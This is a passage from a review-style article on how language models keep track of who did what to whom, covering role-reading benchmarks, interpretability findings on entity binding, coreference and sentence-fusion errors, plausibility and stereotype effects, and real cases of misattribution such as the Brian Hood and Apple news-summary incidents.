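*Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* looks for the parts of a model that produce a role-dependent answer. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) compared openings such as "The courier delivered the package to the", which calls for a place, with the same words ending in "with the", which calls for a vehicle. In a one-billion-parameter model, 20 components accounted for about 90% of the effect they measured. But they studied roles such as place, time and instrument, not actor and target. A passive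 also marks its actor with a preposition, "by", so a similar mechanism may be involved, but this experiment can't show whether it is.

Models' knowledge of the passive may also depend on verbs they already know. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, taught people and models an invented verb, "blorked", using only active sentences. In these sentences, white things always blorked red things, a pattern that fits no English verb. People then placed nouns correctly in passive sentences, with no reliable drop in accuracy compared with active ones. The models, which had at most about 3 billion parameters, did clearly worse on passives than on actives. They succeeded only when the sentences described people blorking drinks, so that the new verb could be treated like "drink" or "sip".

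This doesn't matter for common verbs like "warn" and "delete." A company's private jargon might be riskier, but the experiment retrained small models on the new verb, which is different from a model reading it once in a log.

### What models answer when asked

Older models handled role reversals poorly. *What BERT is not* (2019) tested whether BERT would predict "served" differently after "which waitress the customer had" than after "which customer the waitress had". People's expectations changed sharply when the roles were swapped. Denning and colleagues cite this line of work as evidence that models' predictions were only weakly sensitive to roles.

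Recent models do far better. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, gave 31 models one sentence at a time, with a question about each. The examples below use their sentence patterns to describe the running incident, and the figures are the percentages of correct answers.

| Pattern | Example and question | Llama 3.2 90B | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
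|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative clause | The contractor that the operator warned ran the script. Did the operator run the script? | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two nested clauses | The contractor that the operator that the manager trusted warned ran the script. Who did the manager trust? | 88 | 90 | 98 | 98 |
| Full passive | The contractor who was warned on Monday ran the script. Did the contractor warn someone? | 87 | 98 | 100 | 98 |
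| Shortened passive | The contractor warned on Monday ran the script. Did the contractor warn someone? | 39 | 76 | 95 | 65 |

The three OpenAI models never got the relative-clause question wrong, which would have meant attributing the act to the wrong person. They also got nearly all the full passives right.

The shortened passive is the exception. It leaves out "who was", so "the contractor warned" first looks like the start of an active sentence. GPT-5 got a third of these wrong when set to think little before answering, and thinking longer raised its score by 29 points, to about 94%. The answer key expects "no", although the sentence doesn't strictly rule out that the contractor also warned someone. The full passive comes with the same question, so this can't explain the difference in scores between the two forms. Shortened passives are common in terse logs and headlines, which makes this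 the weakness in the table most likely to matter in practice.

People scored only 32% to 42% on the three harder patterns. These scores are weak evidence of how people normally read, because the words flashed up one at a time and participants had five seconds to answer.

Role reading can become less accurate as a sentence nests more clauses. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested models on sentences with one to six nested clauses. The easiest questions were about what each participant did and who did it to whom. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 99.2% of these correctly for plausible events with one nested clause, and 80.9% with six. For implausible events, such as a mailman seating a waiter, its score fell from 95.4% to 43.0%, so plausibility affected its accuracy more when the grammar was harder. With extended thinking, it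 still answered more than 90% correctly at six clauses, whether or not the events were plausible.

The same model identified the actor and target almost perfectly when a sentence had one of each, but it did not reliably identify who did what when a sentence had seven participants. This result is more relevant than the one for six nested clauses, because people rarely write sentences like that.

Results on ordinary text are similar. Spaulding, Ahmed and Martin (2025), in *On the Role of Semantic Proto-roles in Semantic Analysis*, had GPT-4o label 44,609 roles in a standard collection of annotated text. When it labeled all the participants in an event together, it got about 95% of actors and 94% of targets right. When it labeled them one at a time, its accuracy on actors fell to 79%. Spaulding and colleagues suspect that labeling participants together keeps the model from giving two of them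 the same role.

In a smaller collection, half of the targets that GPT-4o missed were the subject of their sentence, which is normally the actor's position. For example, it labeled "they" as the actor in a sentence about wineskins that would break. Other errors depend on the labeling rules. In the reference labels, computer screens that "displayed" a stock index are not the actor, although many readers would say they are. The true rate of misreading is therefore probably below 5%.

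Most of this evidence is in English. Earlier research cited in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) found that models reacted to reversed roles differently in English, Mandarin and German, so near-perfect scores in English may not carry over to other languages.

### Where the errors in long retellings come from

GPT-5, from 2025, the newest model in these tests, reads short sentences in common patterns almost perfectly. So misreading single sentences probably doesn't explain most of the who-did-what errors that current models make in long retellings. It may explain more of the errors in the chat and news summaries from around 2020, since BART belongs to the same generation as BERT and GPT-2.

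Even so, a model that misread 2% of sentences, as GPT-5 did with full passives, would misread at least one event in about 18% of ten-event retellings. The real share should be much lower, because most sentences in a report are active or have only one sensible reading.

Two known errors also seem to have come from combining information across sentences, rather than from a passive or a cleft. The model that wrote that Freddie wanted to visit his grandmother had to work out who "Nanna" was and who was inviting whom across several turns. GPT-5.4 was condensing a whole paper when it swapped its own rank with Claude's.

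None of these studies had a model retell what it had read, so their results may not apply to retelling. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) raises the possibility that a model uses a different process to answer explicit questions about language than to produce normal text. The questions in these studies were mostly about events, which is closer to normal use. A direct test would find the errors in a long summary, give the model the source sentence for each one by itself, and ask who did what. If the model answered correctly, the error must have come from following the participants through the rest of the text or from writing the summary.

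## How a model keeps each act tied to its actor in a long text

A model that reads each sentence of the incident correctly must still attribute the warning to Ruiz and the run to Hale as it writes. Binding is the process that keeps each act linked to the right person.

Because the facts come from the source text and not from training, the model must store the pairing of each act with its actor in its hidden units. To find this pairing, researchers run a model on two slightly different texts, copy the values of the hidden units at one word from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. Nearly all of this work uses artificial texts and one-word answers, so we have to infer how it applies to real summaries.

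### Tags for things that belong together

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave LLaMA-30b short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. They found that the model marks each name and its country with a matching tag, which they call a binding ID. When asked about Bob, the model picks the country whose tag matches his.

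A tag is a list of numbers added to the word's hidden units. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between two tags from 500 samples, then used it to swap the tags of the two countries without changing the words. The model now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Measured against the original text, its accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the tags of the two names had the same effect. When the researchers swapped both, the changes cancelled out and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

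Tags can also be too similar. When the researchers gave two pairs nearly identical tags in the smaller LLaMA-13b, accuracy dropped to about 50%, the same as guessing between two people. If this also happens in summaries, the model will probably swap facts between people with similar tags, even when their names look nothing alike.

The tags work across different kinds of text. Tags measured on a task about colored shapes gave 71% accuracy on a three-person version of the capitals task, where that task's own tags gave 88% and guessing would give 33%. Feng and Steinhardt found tags in every large enough model from the two families they tested, but they also found that one model solved a question-answering task in another way.

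### Looking back for the answer

The tags seem to record the order in which things appear. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that part of the hidden units mainly encodes whether an item came first, second or later, and showed that this part affects which items the model pairs.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces these order tags through Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers. In the test stories, two people each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. For example, Bob pours beer, then Carla pours coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes her own container holds.

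| Layers | Place in the text | Information in the hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Names and containers | Bob came first and Carla second |
| 33–38 | Drinks | The second drink goes with Carla and her container |
| 34–52 | End of the prompt | The answer is the second drink |
| From 56 | End of the prompt | The answer is "coffee" |

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval step a lookback, because the model uses a tag at the end of the prompt to find a matching tag earlier on. To test the last two rows, they wrote a second story with the people in the opposite order and new drinks, where the correct answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. They copied the hidden units at the end of that prompt into the run on the original story. When they copied a layer after 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 test cases. When they copied one between 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong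 for both stories. The copied information evidently meant "the first drink", which in the original story was Bob's beer.

A model could misattribute an act in a summary the same way. If it attends to the wrong place in the source, it will copy a real name from there and attach it to someone else's act.

The researchers found the same mechanism in Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used only stories that the model had answered correctly, so they showed how binding works and how to break it on purpose, but not whether it breaks this way by itself.

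### Order, associated words and direct pointers

Order tags work well with two or three people. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 items, and found that the models also used two other signals.

One of their examples reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about Tim. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the hidden units at the end of the second text into the run on the first. Each possible signal then led to a different answer:

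| Signal | Copied information | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The second pair | jam |
| Associated word | Whatever goes with Ann | ale |
| Direct pointer | The word "pie" itself | pie |
| None | Nothing the model uses | tea |

At the start and end of a 20-item list, order almost always determined the answer. In the middle, it determined only about 20% of the answers from Gemma 2 2B, the model that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied most closely. The associated word and the pointer determined more of the answers there, and most of the remaining answers came from positions near the one that the order signal indicated.

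They summed this up in a formula that gives each item *i* a score:

score(*i*) = *w*₁ · N(*i*; *p*, σ²) + *w*₂ · [*i* = *a*] + *w*₃ · [*i* = *d*]

N is a bell curve centered on *p*, the place indicated by order, and its width σ is greatest near the middle of the list. The brackets equal 1 for the item that the associated word (*a*) or the pointer (*d*) picks out, and 0 for all others. The weights *w* set the strength of each signal. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 against the model's actual probabilities. A version that used only exact order scored 0.44, which is worse than giving every item the same chance.

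The 20% comes from an experiment that deliberately sets the signals against each other, so it is not an error rate. In an ordinary run, all the signals point to the same item. When two of them pointed to the same answer, Gemma consistently gave it. But when the copied name or pointer referred to something absent from the text, the model relied on order, and its answers scattered around the right place. The formula therefore predicts that if the sharper signals fail, the model should attribute an act in the middle of a list to a neighbor of the correct actor, because the bell curve favors nearby items.

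### When the right pairing is there but the answer is wrong

All these experiments forced models to make errors. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) studied mistakes that 16 open models made on their own. Each model read eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens. It then had to give the action word paired with one of the nouns. The best model, Qwen2.5 14B, got 97.9% right.

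The researchers also trained a classifier to read the correct pairing from the hidden units. When a model answered wrongly, the classifier identified the right action about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for choosing one of the eight actions at random. So in some wrong answers, the correct pairing was still present in the hidden units but the model failed to use it. In a separate test on eight models, pushing the hidden units toward the classifier's answer raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points, but it also made between 3% and 36% of the previously right answers wrong.

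*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 pairs of short stories. The stories in each pair were nearly identical, but one contradicted itself. At the contradictory sentence, a classifier using the models' hidden units could tell the two versions apart about 80% of the time. By the end of the story it did much worse, especially with small models, and most models rated the two versions almost equally coherent. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the information may have faded, or that it may have stayed at the contradictory sentence, where the model could look back to it. If it stayed, the models mostly didn't use it in their ratings.

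### Five contractors on one shift

Suppose five contractors were on duty instead of one, and the log contains these entries: "Dunn ran the backup script. Hall ran the indexing script. Hale ran the clean-up script. Hart ran the billing script. Webb ran the reporting script." The model has begun a sentence with "The clean-up script was started by", and the next word must be a name.

Order favors the third contractor, Hale, but some of the probability goes to Hall and Hart on either side. The associated word can't help much here. A model reads from left to right, so the hidden units it computed for "Hale" can't contain "clean-up", which comes later. It needs a direct pointer from the script back to Hale. If the sentence began with "Hale started the", the model could use the name to find the script. Both signals are sharp and there are only five items, so a current model should normally get this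 right either way.

Similar names can also make it hard to keep people apart. A word associated with a person identifies them only if it fits no one else, so "the contractor" doesn't help when the text has five contractors. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes similar errors by AI agents that had several possible targets. Across all the models tested, the agents never chose the wrong tool, but they sometimes used the right tool on the wrong target. Some moved an internal meeting instead of the intended launch event, and some e-mailed the wrong Alex. The agents were carrying out tasks rather than retelling events, but their errors show that a model can get an act right and its target wrong.

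*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of similarity between records separately from the effect of text length. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 12B each had to find one record among 300 in texts of about 20,000 tokens. The researchers varied how easily the other records could be mistaken for the target. The results fit the idea that the number of confusable records matters as well as the total length.

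In the table below, the middle column comes from experiments, and the last column is an inference about summaries.

| Change to the log | Found in tests | Likely error in a retelling |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty contractors instead of five | The order signal blurs in the middle of the list | Hale's act goes to Hall or Hart |
| Two contractors called Alex | Agents e-mailed the wrong Alex | One Alex gets the other's act |
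| "A contractor" in place of every name | Without a usable word or pointer, answers scatter around the right place | Details of one run move to the next |
| Pages of other text between entries | The associated word weakens, and order fades for early items | Acts from early in the log go to the wrong person |

### Pronouns and changing descriptions

Real reports usually replace some names with pronouns or descriptions. The incident report might continue, "He ran the script anyway. The vendor's man had done the same in March." The model has to work out that "he" is Hale, and whether "the vendor's man" is too, before it can tie either act to anyone. The binding experiments used distinct names throughout, so they don't show whether a pronoun gets the same tag as the name it stands for.

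A model may treat one person as two. *Story Ribbons* (2025) presents a tool that uses a language model to chart the plots of novels and other stories. It reports that the tool listed Polyphemus and the Cyclops as separate characters in the *Odyssey*. For *The Metamorphosis*, the tool listed both Mr. and Mrs. Samsa and "Gregor's parents", who are the same two people. *LLM_annotate* (2026), which describes a program that collects the actions of fictional characters, warns that one character's actions can end up in separate lists when the character's name changes between sections.

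A retelling that makes one person seem like two can mislead without stating anything false. If Hale is the contractor, "Ruiz warned Hale. A contractor later ran the script" is true, but readers can't tell from it that the person who ran the script had been warned, which an investigator would want to know.

Merging two people produces an outright error. If a second contractor, referred to as "the vendor's man", ran a script in March and the retelling takes him to be Hale, it wrongly says that Hale ran the script. Attempts to repair splits can also merge people. *LLM_annotate* has a step that looks for different names of one character, and its made-up sample output pairs Itchy with Scratchy, who are two characters.

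Coreference resolution is the task of grouping all mentions of the same person or thing. According to *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2026), systems based on large language models still lagged behind the best specialized ones in the previous round of this competition. Most documents in the widely used test collections are short or medium-length, often under 1,000 tokens, because annotators find it hard to follow every participant through a long text. High scores on these collections would be weak evidence that a system can link "the contractor" on page 40 of a report to someone named on page 3.

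### Merging two people's sentences

Summaries save space partly by combining sentences, which gives a model another chance to mix people up. "Ruiz warned about the script" and "Hale ran it" can accurately become "Ruiz warned about the script and Hale ran it". But if the model drops "Hale", Ruiz appears to have done both. *InFi-Check* deliberately inserts errors of this kind.

*Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) examined five systems and found that they often simply joined chunks of text from different sentences. *Learning to Fuse Sentences with Transformers for Summarization* (2020) notes that merged sentences are prone to errors. It also reports that they made up only 6% of the summary sentences from one 2017 system, compared with 32% of those written by people. The older systems therefore avoided some of these errors by rarely merging sentences.

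Newer models can also have trouble reading a merged sentence. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave models pairs of sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", then asked who prepares or consumes what. People find this easy, but Qwen3 32B barely beat guessing, and larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, regularly got it wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most consistently correct.

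When each fact had its own sentence, most models were nearly perfect. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob". Bogdan and Lindsey attribute the difference to where a model can store each pairing of person and act. In the difficult version, both people come before the food, so the model has to store two pairings at one word. In the easier version, each name comes after the food, so the model can store each pairing at a separate name.

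A separate experiment on Qwen3 32B supports the idea that a model can store information without using it to answer a question. While the model reads about Bob, its hidden units also contain information about Alice, whom the text has just described. But when Bogdan and Lindsey changed this second copy of Alice's information, the model's answer about who was tall stayed the same, because it took the answer from Alice's own sentence.

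The models had to answer the merged-sentence questions immediately. Bogdan and Lindsey point out that a model allowed to reason first will often split such a sentence into separate ones, which should remove most of the difficulty. The result matters most for quick summaries, and for long reports that a model summarizes in parts before summarizing the summaries. In that second step, the model reads sentences that the first step already merged.

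### Text length and the number of participants

Longer texts usually have more people in them, so a drop in accuracy could come from the length or the number of people. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated the two by adding filler sentences to shorter lists until they were as long as a list of 20 items. The blurring of order still depended mainly on the number of items, but length also mattered once there was much more filler. With 10,000 tokens of filler, Gemma 2 2B retained almost no information about order in the first half of the list, except for the first item.

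*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) used short stories in which characters move objects around, then asked where an object ended up. When human readers had to name the place themselves, their accuracy fell from 87% with one object to 65% with three objects and several moves. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no clear difference. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both from 2024, stayed close to perfect even with four objects in four places. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the human readers had only 40 seconds per story. The questions never asked who had moved the object.

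More characters don't always make a story harder for a model to follow. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) kept stories at 100 events and added characters. This barely affected how well GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 answered questions about what characters believed, and GPT-4 got better at questions about what had actually happened. However, the extra characters mostly appeared in filler events, and a story in which five contractors all run scripts is harder than one in which only two of five people do anything relevant.

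The evidence is less reassuring for long inputs. Chroma, a company that sells a database for supplying models with selected text, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and the Claude 4 generation, and found that they became less reliable as inputs grew. Chroma has a commercial interest in that result, but the result is consistent with what happened to the order signal in Gemma. A common test called MRCR comes closer to the problem of similar participants. *TrajLong* (2026) describes it as a test in which a model has to find and reproduce one particular response in a long conversation full of similar requests. Even a perfect score would not show that the model could also say who made each request.

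*When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent models in this group of studies, but on writing stories instead of retelling them. It had 12 models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, continue stories step by step, and checked each step for contradictions with earlier ones. Larger models kept a story going for longer but did not reliably contradict themselves less. Drożdż and Heilbron, by contrast, found that larger models were generally better at tracking objects, with scores rising from 53.5% to 89.6% between the smallest and largest models in one family. The contradictions in *When Stories Evolve* could concern any established fact, so the study doesn't give a rate for who-did-what errors. But its results are a reason to doubt that near-perfect scores on short, tidy stories will carry over to a long incident log.

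## When expectation overrides the text

When a model loses track of who did something, it still has to write a name, and its training favors the one that usually fits. Doctors treat patients and police officers arrest suspects far more often than the reverse. These expectations usually help, for example by ruling out that 1,200 records deleted a script. But if a source reports that a patient treated a doctor, they make the model more likely to name the wrong person.

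A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a reader weighs the wording of a sentence against how common each event is:

odds in favor of the text = (how much better the wording fits the event as written) / (how much more common the opposite event is)

In an example with invented figures, the words "The patient treated the doctor" might fit their literal meaning 10,000 times better than the reverse, but doctors treat patients 500 times as often as patients treat doctors. The odds in favor of the literal meaning are then only 20 to 1, which leaves about a 5% chance that the sentence is taken to mean the doctor treated the patient. For "The chef pushed the painter", neither direction is more common, so the odds stay at 10,000 to 1.

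Language models also favor what is probable, though they may not do anything like this calculation. *Embers of autoregression* reports that they perform worse when the right answer is improbable text, and an accurate sentence about an unusual event tends to be improbable.

Unusual events are therefore the natural test of whether a model follows its source. The first two examples below come from Denning and colleagues.

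| Sentence | Where expectation points | What a correct answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| The ball was kicked by the boy. | To the right actor | Very little, because common sense is enough |
| The chef was pushed by the painter. | Nowhere | The reader used the grammar |
| The doctor was treated by the patient. | To the wrong actor | The grammar won against expectation |

### What models expect

*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to measure these expectations. It used pairs of sentences with the roles exchanged, and scored each sentence by summing the log probabilities that a model gave its words. A model passed if the plausible sentence scored higher. In 128 pairs, the other sentence was usually impossible, as in "The laptop bought the teacher". In another 129, both participants were people or animals and the other sentence was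 merely unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny".

| Percentage of pairs correct | People | MPT | GPT-J | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible against impossible | 100 | 97 | 93 | 95 | 98 | 95 |
| Likely against unlikely | 95 | 84 | 75 | 74 | 78 | 77 |

These sentences had no source text, so the scores measure expectation alone. They suggest that expectation protected well against absurd role swaps but poorly against swaps between two people, because two people can usually do the same things to each other.

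Some apparent knowledge of events may be word association. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) gave 35 models pairs such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" and the same sentence ending in "the brake". Only the explorer could conceivably write a parking ticket, but "brake" is associated with "car". On pairs like this, every model performed at chance or worse, and smaller models often beat larger ones. If association has the same effect in retellings, a model retelling a report about a damaged database could name the database administrator as the person responsible, even if a cleaner had caused the damage by pulling out a plug.

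Newer models judge plausibility much better than older ones. In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) had eight psycholinguistics students rate the plausibility of 120 sentences. Some described a goalie, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina catching a soccer ball by hand on a soccer field. GPT-5.1's ratings matched the students' about as well as the students' ratings matched one another, with a kappa of 0.53 in both cases. But even the best model correctly classified only 57% of the events that were slightly implausible.

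A model with better expectations about the world should guess more accurately when the source is vague. But those expectations could also make it more likely to misreport odd events in the source, so knowing more about the world doesn't necessarily make a model more reliable.

### Unusual events in text

Madhusudan and colleagues, whose nested sentences came up earlier, asked three models who had done something to a given participant. Without extended thinking, the models averaged 74.6% for plausible events and 59.5% for implausible ones, although the grammar was the same. The gap widened as the sentences contained more nested clauses, as it did in Claude's scores earlier.

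A model can misread a sentence about an unlikely event even when it reasons at length. In one case, Gemini's written reasoning led it to conclude that nobody in the sentence read the mailman his rights, though the grammar made clear that the teacher did. Claude worked through the same sentence and answered correctly.

A simultaneous second task can have a similar effect to harder grammar. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) mixed sums into sentences, placing one number or symbol between each pair of words. The models had to answer a question about each sentence with no sums, with sums to ignore, and with sums to solve. Some sentences described implausible events, such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail".

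GPT-4o misread implausible sentences more often when it also had to do sums, in four of the six sentence patterns. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini also tended to misread them more often, but their accuracy stayed close to 100%. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 did worse even when they only had to ignore the sums, so the presence of the sums in the text, rather than the work of solving them, may explain the drop.

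The errors clustered in sentences that would sound normal without their small grammatical words. Without "was" and "by", the example is roughly "bartender blend cocktail". GPT-4o often failed on such passives. Along with o3-mini and o4-mini, it also had trouble with sentences like "The chef sent the friend to the gift". A model writing a summary also has to select, shorten and rephrase at the same time. It is an open question whether that work has the same effect as arithmetic.

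Models don't always rely too much on plausibility. Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, used ambiguous Turkish sentences, such as one about the bodyguard of a fashion model who ran away from reporters. Either person could have run, but the fashion model is more likely to have done so. The judgments of 86 Turkish speakers followed plausibility closely. In three language models, plausibility shifted the preferred reading only weakly, inconsistently or in the wrong direction. Two of the three were very small, and Karakaş compared the probabilities of possible continuations instead of asking the models a question. Still, the result gives reason not to assume that common sense is behind every case where a model names the wrong actor.

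### Reversed scenes in pictures

Some of the clearest evidence that models replace an odd event with a normal one comes from images. Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing vs. Believing*, made 400 pictures of scenes with the usual roles reversed, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger or a bear cub bottle-feeding a zookeeper. People and models chose between a description of the reversed scene and one of the ordinary scene. In a second test, each model first described the picture in its own words, and a judge model then made the choice from that description alone.

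| | Correct when answering directly | Correct from the model's own description |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.8% | not tested |
| Grok 4.3 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5% | 83.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.3% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B (open) | 38.0% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B (open) | 36.0% | 59.6% |

Most of the open models scored well below 50% when answering directly, although Ling and colleagues call the open models' direct answers chance-level. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so these models evidently picked the ordinary scene more often than not. Qwen3-VL must have picked up more than its answers suggest, because its descriptions led the judges to the right choice twice as often as it chose correctly itself.

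The second test is closer to retelling, and all four commercial models did worse on it than when they answered directly. Ling and colleagues think models often "correct" a strange scene while describing it. Descriptions that were vague about who was doing what would also lower the score, and the published figures don't separate the two causes.

The judges also answered the questions using the image generator's text instructions, and got about 98% right. Leading models can therefore identify unusual roles correctly when they read a clear description. But these instructions described the reversal in detail, which few incident reports would do.

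The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B on 60% of the scenes while leaving the part that processes images unchanged. Its score on the rest rose from 42.5% to 57.5%, which showed that image processing was not the only problem. Letting open models reason before answering usually helped too, but it produced new kinds of failure: some models dismissed scenes as physically impossible, and others reached the correct answer in their reasoning but then gave the opposite one.

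### Stereotypes about who acts

Expectations about events overlap with stereotypes about people. A common test uses sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The farmer visited the librarian and asked him about the library hours". In context, "him" refers to the librarian, but a model that relies on the stereotype of a female librarian may choose the farmer. Replacing "him" with "her" makes the sentence fit the stereotype, so the difference in accuracy between the two versions shows how much the model relies on it.

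Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues ran this test on five open models in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026). The models were less accurate when the sentence broke the stereotype, by 6.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5 32B and 29.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the gap shrank steadily as the models got larger, from 20 points at 7 billion parameters to 6.7 at 32 billion. The researchers did not test the leading commercial models.

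They then added errors typical of people learning English, such as wrong prepositions and missing articles. When about 20% of the words had errors, which is at the upper end of what learners typically produce, the gap grew by roughly 2.5 to 4.5 points in every model. The growth came from the sentences that broke the stereotype. Notes typed in a hurry during an outage may carry a similar risk, particularly if a retelling replaces each pronoun with a name, because misreading "she" would then attribute an act to the wrong person.

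A text that doesn't say who did something does even less to prevent stereotyped answers. Marcuzzi and colleagues also asked models questions that the text left open, such as which of two people was the secretary, and removed the option of answering "unknown". The models gave the answer that matched the gender stereotype about 53% to 62% of the time. A real summary can leave the point open, so these figures show which answer models favor when they have to guess, not how often they would guess in a summary.

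Rewriting whole texts is a more realistic test, but the available study concerns gender rather than actor and target. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 short texts, once in a journalistic style and once to be funnier. When the original used "he" or "she", the models changed a person's gender in fewer than 5% of cases. When it used "they" or no pronoun, they often added a gender in line with stereotypes, such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. In one text, Eli Thompson cooked dinner for "the husband", which the rewrite changed to "her husband".

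An explicit word in the source thus prevented most of these errors, as the clear descriptions did for the reversed scenes. The errors are most likely where the source leaves out the relevant detail or is hard to follow.

### Retelling without a source

When a model retells events from memory, its context contains nothing that could correct an expectation. In early 2023, people told Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, that ChatGPT was naming him as a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal. The scandal was real, but Hood's lawyers said he was the one who told the authorities about the bribes. He had worked for Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, and nobody ever charged him with a crime. He threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation but later dropped the matter.

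ChatGPT had blamed the crime on the man who reported it. At the time it normally answered from its weights alone, so this was very probably an error of recall. Any more specific explanation is inference, because people outside OpenAI could not inspect the model. News stories about the scandal put Hood's name near words like "bribery" and "guilty", and most people named in such stories are suspects. A model that retained the link between Hood and the scandal but not his role might well make him a suspect too.

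The case of Martin Bernklau looks similar but may have a different cause. Bernklau, a German journalist, had reported on trials around Tübingen for many years. When he entered his name into Microsoft's Copilot in 2024, it described him as a convicted child abuser and an escapee from a psychiatric hospital. These descriptions appear to be of people he had written about.

Many accounts attribute this error to the model mixing up associations from its training. But Copilot could also search the web and add the results to its context, so it may have found Bernklau's articles and misread them. A court report typically names its author once, at the top, and doesn't describe anything the author did. It describes only the acts of the defendant, whose name German newspapers often withhold. A model searching these reports for what Bernklau had done would find only crimes. Both explanations are guesses,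 since the public doesn't know what Copilot had in its context.

A third case certainly had a source. In December 2024, Apple's software condensed several BBC news alerts on an iPhone into one notification, which included the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione had not shot himself. He was under arrest, accused of killing Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended these summaries for news apps.

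The summary kept Mangione as the one who fired but also made him the target. Expectation could have caused this error, because news stories about gunmen often end in suicide. Compression could also have caused it. If a headline mentions a shooting and names only the suspect, a model cutting it to four words has just one name for both roles. Anyone who opened the original alerts could see this error, unlike the one about Hood.

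### The reversal curse

Models also have trouble reversing a relation between two names. If a model learns in training that "A is B", it may fail to answer a question that starts from B. Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in 2023. In their best-known example, GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

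One possible explanation is that models don't learn that "father" and "son" describe the same relation from opposite ends. Another is that they learn to produce the second name after the first and can't produce the names in reverse order. To find out which is right, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, 2026) trained small models from scratch on text about invented families, so they knew exactly what the training data contained.

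| What the model read | Question | Needs the opposite relation? | Reverses the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is the father of B | A is the father of whom? | No | No |
| A is the father of B | Who is the son of A? | Yes | No |
| A is the father of B | Who is the father of B? | No | Yes |

With suitable training, the models answered more than 95% of questions like the second one correctly, so they could handle opposite relations. They did far worse when the order changed. The same gap appeared for friendship, even though reversing the names doesn't change the relation. The gap nearly disappeared when Zhu and colleagues included facts about people's jobs in both orders. It was also nearly absent in a diffusion model, which doesn't have to write from left to right. These results suggest that word order is the main cause.

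The reversal curse is mainly a problem of recall. Training on "A is the father of B" teaches a model to predict B from A, but does little to help it predict A from B. If the same sentence is in the context, the model has already read A when it reaches B. It can store the link to A at B, so a later question about B can lead back to A. Berglund and colleagues found that large models could reverse a statement placed in the prompt.

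This ability doesn't come automatically, however. Zhu and colleagues' small models also did worse on reversed questions when the statement was in the prompt. Their training data gave family relations in only one order, whereas a large model's training data includes most common relations in both orders. Recent models answer questions about relative clauses almost perfectly, which suggests that they no longer make this kind of error on short texts.

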